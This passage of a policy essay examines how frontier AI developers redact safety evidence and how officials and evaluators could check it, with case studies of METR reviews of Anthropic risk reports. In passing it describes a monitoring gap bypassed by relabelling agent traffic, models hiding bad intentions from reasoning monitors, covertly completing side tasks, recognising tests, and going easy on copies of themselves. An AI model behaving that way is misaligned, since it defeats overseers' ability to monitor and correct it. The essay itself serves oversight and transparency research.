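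Criminals could intercept raw records sent to officials, and some officials might misuse them. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different material to different agencies, such as hacking results to a cybersecurity agency and biology results to a biosecurity agency. This limits the damage from a leak, but it is a poor way to check an AI grader that makes mistakes in several subjects. Each agency might find two or three missed failures and treat them as isolated errors, so at least one office needs to know how often the grader was wrong overall.

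Developers may also resist handing over the record because it could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability arising from their reports, so that they keep testing rigorously even when the law requires them to disclose the results, and penalising any that misreport deliberately or negligently. They would also remove companies' names from some reports before sharing them with other developers and experts, though officials would see the names. However, there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company a report described, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations themselves could reveal it.

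*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that outside reviewers could keep their reviews confidential when a company fears revealing inadequate internal processes. That might persuade a reluctant company to accept a review, but it protects the company's reputation rather than its security or trade secrets. Inadequate processes are also among the things the public would most want to know about. The paper concludes that the remaining risk to a company's reputation probably doesn't outweigh the need for the information.

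In the United States, free-speech law affects what the government can require a public summary to include. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to publish the number of transcripts an AI graded, the number people read, and how often those readers disagreed with the AI should fit that description. It would be easier to challenge a rule that made developers state how dangerous their model is.

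### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 4,000 test sessions, and an AI grader flags 60 of the transcripts as failures. The public summary reports this result as 1.5%.

Staff then check the grader. They read all 60 flagged transcripts and agree that 54 of them, or 90%, are failures. They also read 200 of the 3,940 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find 4 failures that the grader missed, or 2%. If the grader missed the same share of failures in the transcripts nobody read, the total is:

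estimated failures = 54 + (4 ÷ 200) × 3,940 ≈ 133

That is 3.3% of the 4,000 sessions, more than twice the published figure. The grader caught only about 41% of the estimated failures.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on four transcripts. A 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged transcripts that are failures runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Adding the 54 confirmed failures gives a total of 76 to 253, or 1.9% to 6.3% of all sessions, so even the low end is above 1.5%. Each failure in the sample represents almost 20 transcripts, so if one of the four was misread, the estimate would fall by about half a percentage point. If staff had read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 failures, the range would have narrowed to roughly 2.6% to 4.4%.

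All of this assumes that staff chose the 200 transcripts at random and judged them correctly. If they had picked the most suspicious-looking ones, they couldn't apply the 2% to the rest.

Now suppose the developer redacts the human check from the public version.

| Recipient | What they have | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The public, with no sign of a redaction | 60 of 4,000 flagged | The grader flagged 1.5%, which many readers will take for the failure rate |
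| The public, with a redaction statement | The same figure, and a note that the conclusion depends on a redacted human check | The failure rate may not be 1.5%, but it could be higher or lower |
| Officials with only a summary | The same figure, unless their summary includes the check | No more than the public can |
| Officials with the full record | All transcripts, grades and human readings | The rate is about 3.3%, probably between 1.9% and 6.3%, and reading more transcripts would narrow the range |
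| An outside evaluator with the full record | The same as those officials | The same, and the evaluator can tell the public that 1.5% is too low if its agreement allows |

Publishing only half of the human check could mislead readers more than publishing none of it. If the developer disclosed only that people had confirmed 90% of the flags, readers would reasonably lower their estimate from 1.5% to 1.35%, which would be further from the truth even though every published number was accurate.

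The developer would also struggle to justify redacting the counts, since they are no more useful to a competitor than any other failure rate. Knowing that the grader misses more than half of all failures might help an attacker, especially if the company uses the same grader to monitor its customers, but the four transcripts would help much more. The developer could withhold the transcripts and still publish the counts.

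### Whether a redaction statement is compulsory

A compulsory redaction statement would make it harder for the developer in the example to leave readers with the 1.5% figure. The developer would have to publish the result of the human check or admit that its conclusion depended on something readers couldn't see.

A redaction statement can be short. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR states that, except where noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". A reader who trusts METR can then rely on the published reasoning without worrying much about the redactions.

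The word "important" leaves room for judgment, so it matters who writes the statement. A company that believes its model is safe may sincerely think that four missed failures are unimportant. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator state whether redactions are material to its report's conclusions, and that it keep editorial control so the developer can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This arrangement is better because the evaluator has less to lose from admitting that a conclusion depends on redacted evidence.

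A redaction statement can reveal too much. If a company announces that it has removed a description of an unfixed flaw in its monitoring, attackers learn there is a flaw to look for. SB 53 allows for this by limiting how much a company must explain, but a tiered system could do better. Officials would receive the complete explanation, and the public would learn at least that the company had removed something and on what general ground. The public would also learn whether the conclusion depended on the removed material, which will rarely help an attacker.

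### Who checks the summary against the record

A redaction statement doesn't reveal omissions, so somebody has to compare the public summary with the underlying record. The EU's Code allows this comparison but doesn't require it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a company could publish a summary of an auditor's report with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. The audit report should list any risks or types of information that the auditor excluded and explain why, including cases where the company denied access. Other auditors who have the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, except where a technique is unique to the first auditor. This would give the summary a second safeguard, because an auditor who was careless or friendly to the company would know that someone else might redo the work.

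Whether an auditor would call the summary "fair" depends on the test used. In the invented example, the sentence "the grader flagged 1.5% of transcripts" matches the record exactly, so it would pass if the auditor checked only that each published number was correct, but fail if the auditor checked whether a typical reader would come away with roughly the right failure rate. The second test is harder to apply because the auditor must judge how people will read the summary, but the first would miss the most important mistake.

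Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor could confirm that a company followed its published procedure for AI grading without discovering that the grader had missed more than half of the failures.

### Who rules on a disputed redaction

Someone who knows the record may still disagree with the company about what to remove. If the company decides, it can remove evidence that makes it look bad, but an evaluator knows less about the company's business and defences, so it may publish something dangerous or commercially valuable by mistake.

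Charnock and colleagues would give the company only a narrow right to redact, but they don't expect that to settle every disagreement. A senior employee responsible for safety would answer for the company's response to the evaluator's findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matures, the most serious concerns would go to a government body as a last resort. Going to the government could help with a redaction dispute, but only if evaluators are free to speak to it.

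A more direct solution would be to have an independent reviewer check redactions. The company would submit each passage it wanted to remove, along with its reason. The reviewer would assess whether publishing the passage would cause the harm the company described, and look for a smaller cut that would prevent the same harm. In the invented example, a reviewer would probably restore the counts from the human check and leave the transcripts out.

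*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers a useful test for commercial secrets, which is whether competitors already know the information. If they do, publishing it does the company little harm, so a reviewer could ask the company to show that they don't. On security, the report would let companies publish general descriptions of risks but handle concrete vulnerabilities more carefully, so a reviewer could insist on the general description.

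The regulator that receives the full record is an obvious candidate for the job, since it has already seen the passage. But it may have its own reasons to keep the evidence secret, particularly if it read the evidence and took no action. Kolt and colleagues include independence among the qualities a government recipient needs, along with information security, technical competence and the capacity to act. A separate panel would have less to hide, but it would cost money and need some of the few people who understand AI development without being employed in it.

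Courts have the necessary independence but are usually too slow. A model may be obsolete before a judge decides whether the public can read about its tests. A reviewer would therefore need a short deadline. The disputed passage should stay out of the public version until the reviewer decides, because nobody can take back a published secret, but the company should have to disclose that someone is disputing the redaction. Otherwise the company could gain by dragging out the dispute.

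### When secrecy lapses

SB 53 makes developers keep redacted material for five years, but doesn't require them to publish it afterward. Many reasons for redaction disappear much sooner. A description of a software flaw becomes far less dangerous once everyone affected has fixed it, so security researchers usually report a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing its details. A company can publish test scenarios once it retires them, and a training method stops being a secret once competitors have worked it out. But instructions for making a biological weapon may never be safe to publish.

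A single expiry date would therefore be too early for some redactions and too late for others. Companies could instead give each redaction an end condition, such as "until we fix this flaw" or "until we stop using this test", and a date by which someone must review it. No end condition makes much sense for the human check in the example, which also suggests that the company should not have redacted it.

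Even late publication would let researchers check whether officials and evaluators judged the evidence well. A company that expects its reasons to become public in two years also has some incentive to give honest ones now.

### Checking evidence without seeing it

Several techniques let people verify particular facts about evidence they can't read in full, which could make both the public summary and the confidential record more trustworthy.

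The simplest way to show that records haven't been altered is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. If the function is sound, changing a single letter produces a different hash, and nobody can find a second file that produces the same one. A developer could publish the hash of its 4,000 transcripts on the day it releases a model. An official who received the transcripts a year later could compute the hash again and confirm that nobody had altered them since. If the secret is only a short number, such as a failure rate, the developer should add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash every plausible percentage and see which one matched.

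Hashes could also make sampling fairer. The developer could publish a separate hash for each transcript, and a public lottery held afterwards could decide which 200 the officials read. The developer then couldn't choose the transcripts or replace any after the draw. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, the developer draws the random samples itself.

A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the developer made the commitment. If staff deleted 50 bad sessions or rewrote them before computing the hashes, the hashes would still match the files.

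*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) uses a similar commitment for models. A company can keep its model's weights secret but publish a hash of them, with proof that a model with those weights produced the reported test results. People can later check that the model answering them has the same weights. The proof doesn't show that the test was good. If an AI judge scored the answers, the judge's scoring would need its own proof.

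### Supervised reading rooms

Some evidence has to be read by a person, which the company can allow on its premises. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions such as vetting and supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take away. They argue that samples of training environments (the simulated tasks on which a company trains its models) carry less commercial risk than the full collection, because such data is sensitive mainly in bulk. The same may be true of many transcripts. An official could read 200 of them on a company computer, take notes on how often the grader was wrong and leave without a copy.

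On-site access can also reveal problems that no document mentions. When a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, METR found that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. A reader who saw only the monitoring results could easily have mistaken the lack of alerts for good behaviour.

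A visitor can see that certain material exists but can't be sure that the company showed everything, and everyone else has to trust the visitor's account. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Supervising the visit makes leaks less likely, but it also lets the company see what interests the visitor. A visitor who brought a list of previously published hashes could at least confirm that the files on the screen were the ones the company had committed to.

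### Attested computation

Officials could send a program to the evidence instead of a person. The program might re-grade all 4,000 transcripts with a judge of the officials' choice and report only the failure rate and how often that judge disagreed with the original one, so officials would not receive any transcripts. In attested computation, specialised hardware runs the program in a sealed area of a computer and signs a statement identifying the program that ran. If the program also hashes its input, officials can confirm that it used the committed transcripts.

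Such a statement is only as reliable as whoever or whatever signed it. The blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026) explains that a signature on an AI output proves that a trusted authority vouches for the output, not that the model ran correctly. It compares this to trusting a software publisher's signature, and says this is enough for many purposes. With sealed hardware, people must trust the manufacturer and hope that attackers haven't found a way in. They must also trust that the transcripts were genuine and that the second judge doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

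### Proving which model produced an output

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust a signer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the problem FlashProve addresses, which is that users currently can't check that an answer came from the model the AI company named. A routing service could have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker could have tampered with the reply.

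FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which reveals nothing about the secret data. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two steps. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. For each request, the provider then produces a proof that a model with those weights generated the reply. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

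Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one high-end chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and that an ordinary processor checked a proof in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

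That overhead would be impractical for a service with millions of users, but perhaps not for a single safety audit. If each of the 4,000 transcripts in the invented example contained 50,000 tokens, one chip processing 110 tokens per second would need about three weeks to prove which model had graded them. Several chips could share the work. The more serious obstacle is that FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, too few for transcripts of that length.

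If the limit rose, officials could confirm that the judge named in a report had produced the grades. Evaluators could confirm that customers are using the model they tested, which is one of the applications Constantin describes. The proof would not show either group whether the model had answered well. In the example, all 4,000 grades could have valid proofs even though the grader missed about 79 failures.

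The software may also contain errors. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of the system's main security properties. However, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team doesn't promise that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code all match, so people have to compare them by hand. No formal checks cover the program that generates the proofs. A bug there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights, which would be a company's main worry.

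Methods that require less computation provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces the full proof with checks on a sample of the computation, relying on statistical properties of neural networks. For a low-stakes customer query, a good chance of being caught may be enough to deter a provider from substituting another model. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a developer's entire audit has more reason to use the full proof, at least for the transcripts it draws at random.

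## What redaction has hidden from readers so far

How much these safeguards are worth depends on what companies have actually redacted. If redaction only removes detail, a reader of the public version will reach the same conclusion as someone with the full text, but with less to back it up. If it removes something that would have changed the reader's mind, the public version is misleading even when every sentence in it is true. The difference is easiest to express in odds:

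odds after reading a passage = odds before × P(passage | claim is true) ÷ P(passage | claim is false)

Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a model's risk is low. A description of how the company filters its training data may be valuable to a rival, but if the company would have written much the same description whether the risk was low or high, the reader's odds stay at 4 to 1. A test result that is twice as likely when the risk is high as when it is low would cut the odds to 2 to 1, lowering the probability that the risk is low from 80% to 67%.

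Nobody can do this calculation for a passage they haven't seen, so almost all the evidence comes from people who have read both the redacted and unredacted versions. In nearly every documented case, those people worked for METR, and the company was usually Anthropic. Anthropic could veto publication of several of the reviews, but it let METR say publicly in early 2026 that reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never been published.

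### Two sabotage reports with marked redactions

In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that the models, acting on their own, would take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic redacted text that would help people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing it. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, its wider technical staff and METR could all see the full text.

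According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions were relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and where its internal research stood. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance.

Two of the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. One covered an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The other covered details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the risk was low for Opus 4.1 as well. It recommended that Anthropic summarise this material, and Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate and some details with METR. Readers therefore learned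 that the evidence existed and that METR found it convincing, but not what it was. METR itself couldn't directly verify the compute estimate.

Here the redacted evidence favoured Anthropic, so removing it made the company's case look weaker than it was. Anyone who read only the public version had good reason to be less sure about Opus 4.1 than METR was.

A more important correction concerned something that wasn't in the report. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on people and monitors being able to read that reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing about them but still have them. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nothing like this had happened. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was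 negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR can't publish the checklist answers, although Anthropic later disclosed some information about this in another model's system card. Readers of the unredacted draft would also have missed the problem, because Anthropic hadn't found it yet.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the five marked redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. METR had minor objections to the labels. Anthropic had marked four passages as intellectual property, but METR considered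 one of them only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had redacted the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. Overall, the redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Redactions to METR's own work have also mostly had little effect. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a similar checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of it affected METR's conclusions. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. METR thought the changes might be large enough to make the older model's good behaviour weak evidence about the newer one. Readers can't check that judgment, but METR says no major conclusion depended on what it removed.

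The Opus 4.6 report left out more than it redacted. METR asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points, and much of what it learned never appeared in the report. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiments behind this finding had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's performance. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

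The public learned of the problem from METR's review. But METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included each fact like this in the report, and its favourable verdict on the redactions covers only the five marked passages.

### Evidence missing from the February report

The next review covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that had no redactions for METR to comment on. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the section still relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

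Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it reported that none of them believed the model met that threshold.

METR saw the survey questions. The crucial one was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have had to choose the same answer. The survey also opened with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher danger level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might have lowered the answers.

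The published count was also wrong. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with each of them. METR wrote in its Opus 4.6 review that all five then changed their answers, but it later learned from Anthropic that one had never directly answered the question. So 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up. METR (2026) rated the miscount a significant issue in its original review of the section, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

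METR found the evidence in the report inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Unpublished benchmark results, examples of the model's mistakes and information about how Anthropic's staff used it made the risk look lower, but not by enough to settle the question. The unpublished wording of the survey, however, made Anthropic's main published evidence look much weaker.

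Even if Anthropic had truthfully stated that it redacted nothing, readers would not have known that "none of the participants" could describe a group that included people who thought the chance was 45%.

### A report that companies could leave silently

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would deliberately cause harm, as things stood between 16 February and 16 March. According to METR's outline of the process, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company and needed that company's approval to include its non-public evidence in the public report.

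In its redaction statement, METR reported no important redactions by the participating companies beyond those it noted. But METR had also offered each company a silent exit, so a company that disliked its findings could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it. The redaction statement would not have covered that company, because it would no longer have been a participant.

Nothing suggests that a company used this option to leave. If one had, the published report would have looked normal and would probably have been more reassuring, since the company with the worst findings has the most reason to leave. The option may well have helped METR recruit four competitors for a first attempt, but it also means that readers can't treat the published findings as a fair sample of what METR would have found at every company it approached.

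### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, covering the period up to 15 July 2026, came out on 14 August. In it, the company disclosed a good deal that it could have kept quiet. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, and revealed an internal model that it doesn't plan to release. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, which The Next Web highlighted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came away with a moderately better view of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

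The most revealing difference between the public and private versions concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems, and that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", with the private version. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have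 been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. If the true figure was as likely to be above 1.97 as below it, and the uncertainty was much larger than 0.03, the chance that it exceeded 2 was just under half. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance somewhat. Still, hardly any reader would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company might already have passed 2.

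The number matters because doubling the speed of AI progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and crossing it can make an external review compulsory. Readers did not learn until 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the public report, that METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July.

The missing text changed what a reader would conclude about the speed of research, though METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. Even if Anthropic was right to withhold the measurements behind its estimate, it is hard to see what a rival would gain from learning that the company was unsure.

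Anthropic redacted one incident from the August report entirely. Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic published, mentions the incident, and section 2.20 of the report confirms it. Disclosing that the incident exists is better than saying nothing, because readers can ask about it and an outside reviewer can investigate. But readers can't tell whether it was a minor embarrassment or the worst thing in the report, so they have almost no basis for revising their estimates in either direction.

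METR's separate review of the report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't interfere with the review, but weaker evidence about omissions, because the reviewers had the full report but not the transcripts and data behind it.

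### METR's November assessment

METR had much wider access for its study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time at the company, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

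Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

acceleration = AECI points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ AECI points gained per year before that

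METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, a year of work could bring anywhere from about 13 months to almost three years of progress at the old rate.

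The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Some of the data that Anthropic allowed METR to publish covered unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that including these models in the chart raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also ruled out an explanation that the released models alone had allowed, that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Until then, outsiders had lacked scores that made lasting acceleration look more likely, and no published document showed that those scores were missing.

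METR had to leave much more out of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the opening redaction statement, METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

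The assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In the table and in notes in the text, METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see where the argument has gaps, which they could not do with the February report. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

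Two outside readers, Mowshowitz and Cotra, picked out the conclusions that lost the most support. Cotra, who did so in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | The AECI analysis and its alternatives | A wide range of other evidence of acceleration |
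| AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration | Some interview remarks and informal staff polls | At least part of METR's reasoning |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Little beyond the conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Readers would most want to check the conclusion about AI's share. A doubling caused mainly by hiring wouldn't count towards Anthropic's threshold, and the published remarks leave AI's share unclear. One researcher told METR that staff now tried far more ideas because AI could implement them quickly, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run. Lorica (2026) notes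 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Readers have to weigh several other explanations without the evidence METR used.

A modest error about the speed-up can lead to a large error about what AI is doing inside the company. Cotra works this out step by step. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must speed up by more than a factor of 2 to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing for experiments. If these matter about equally and computing for experiments doesn't speed up, then:

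speed-up in researchers' work ≈ (speed-up in algorithms)²

That gives a range of 4 to 9. Cotra then raises her estimate to about 10, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She stresses that this is very uncertain. If AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration, the figure for its contribution would be much lower, but most of the evidence readers would need to check this is redacted.

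Cotra still concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The redactions therefore didn't keep an informed reader from reaching the main conclusion, but they made it difficult for a sceptical reader to argue with it.

METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The METR team wasn't unanimous. Readers thus have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, and some might have sided with the dissenters if they had seen the same data. METR says readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of carrying out its scaling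 policy, also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Much of the uncertainty also disappeared as the finding spread. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. METR's public report includes that limit, so more disclosure wouldn't have prevented the omission.

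### How much of the evidence AI produced

Most of the evidence in these cases did not come from one AI judging another. The February conclusion rested mainly on a staff survey. The Frontier Risk Report combined METR's tests with information from the companies, including answers to a questionnaire. In August, Claude reviewed the Risk Report, but people at Anthropic made the final risk judgments. For the November assessment, METR used AI to help analyse data but based its estimates on benchmark scores, interviews and its staff's judgment. These cases are good evidence of how companies redact, but they can't show how often redaction hides a mistake by an AI grader.

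The two sabotage reports come closer. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic cited trials in which people and AI auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into models. METR thought those flaws were too obvious for the trials to be good evidence about subtle ones. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied more heavily on synthetic test scenarios. In some of them, the model had to monitor another copy of itself and might have been inclined to overlook bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. METR's main objection, which it could make from the public text, was that Opus 4.6 may have recognised such scenarios as tests.

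Anthropic also used an AI model to scan the simulated tasks on which it trains Claude, looking for any that rewarded seeking power. METR initially rated the information about these scans a significant issue. After Anthropic privately shared more about the results, the human review and some additional scans, METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. People at Anthropic had done a basic check of those and found they didn't seem more worrying than the rest.

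METR suggested that Anthropic reword the scanning prompt to cover the incentives created by the scoring, use several different models for such scans, and ideally have people verify the results. To make suggestions like these, a reviewer needs to know the prompt, the failure rate and the extent of the human checks, which are all part of the underlying record. METR got the failure rate from private correspondence, so even a reader who could see the text behind all five of the report's marked redactions would not have found it.

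## Whether officials can obtain, judge and act on confidential evidence

METR could find these gaps because Anthropic agreed to answer its questions. Officials ought to be better placed, since some can demand answers. But their access protects the public only if they can get the record, understand it, keep it safe and act on what they find.

### A request from Parliament

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven MPs from three parties, asked Anthropic on 27 November 2026 for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment of the company. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it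 a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still be shown in confidence to a committee that has to judge the risks. As of early December, the deadline had not passed and the request was still open.

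Byrne's argument is stronger than Anthropic's stated reason for refusing. The company fears helping rival developers, but MPs don't train models. Anthropic could reply that MPs do most of their work in public, and that eleven of them are more likely to leak the report than a few specialist officials. That would be a reason to let the committee read it in a supervised room instead of sending a copy, but it wouldn't justify a refusal.

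If Anthropic did refuse, the committee could do little. Commons committees can formally call for documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to enforce such a demand, especially against a company based in California. The committee would have the same difficulty if it asked for the transcripts of an automated audit, although this dispute is not about one AI grading another.

### When access is voluntary

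The UK AI Security Institute used to test Anthropic's models before release, by agreement with the company. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

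The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad.

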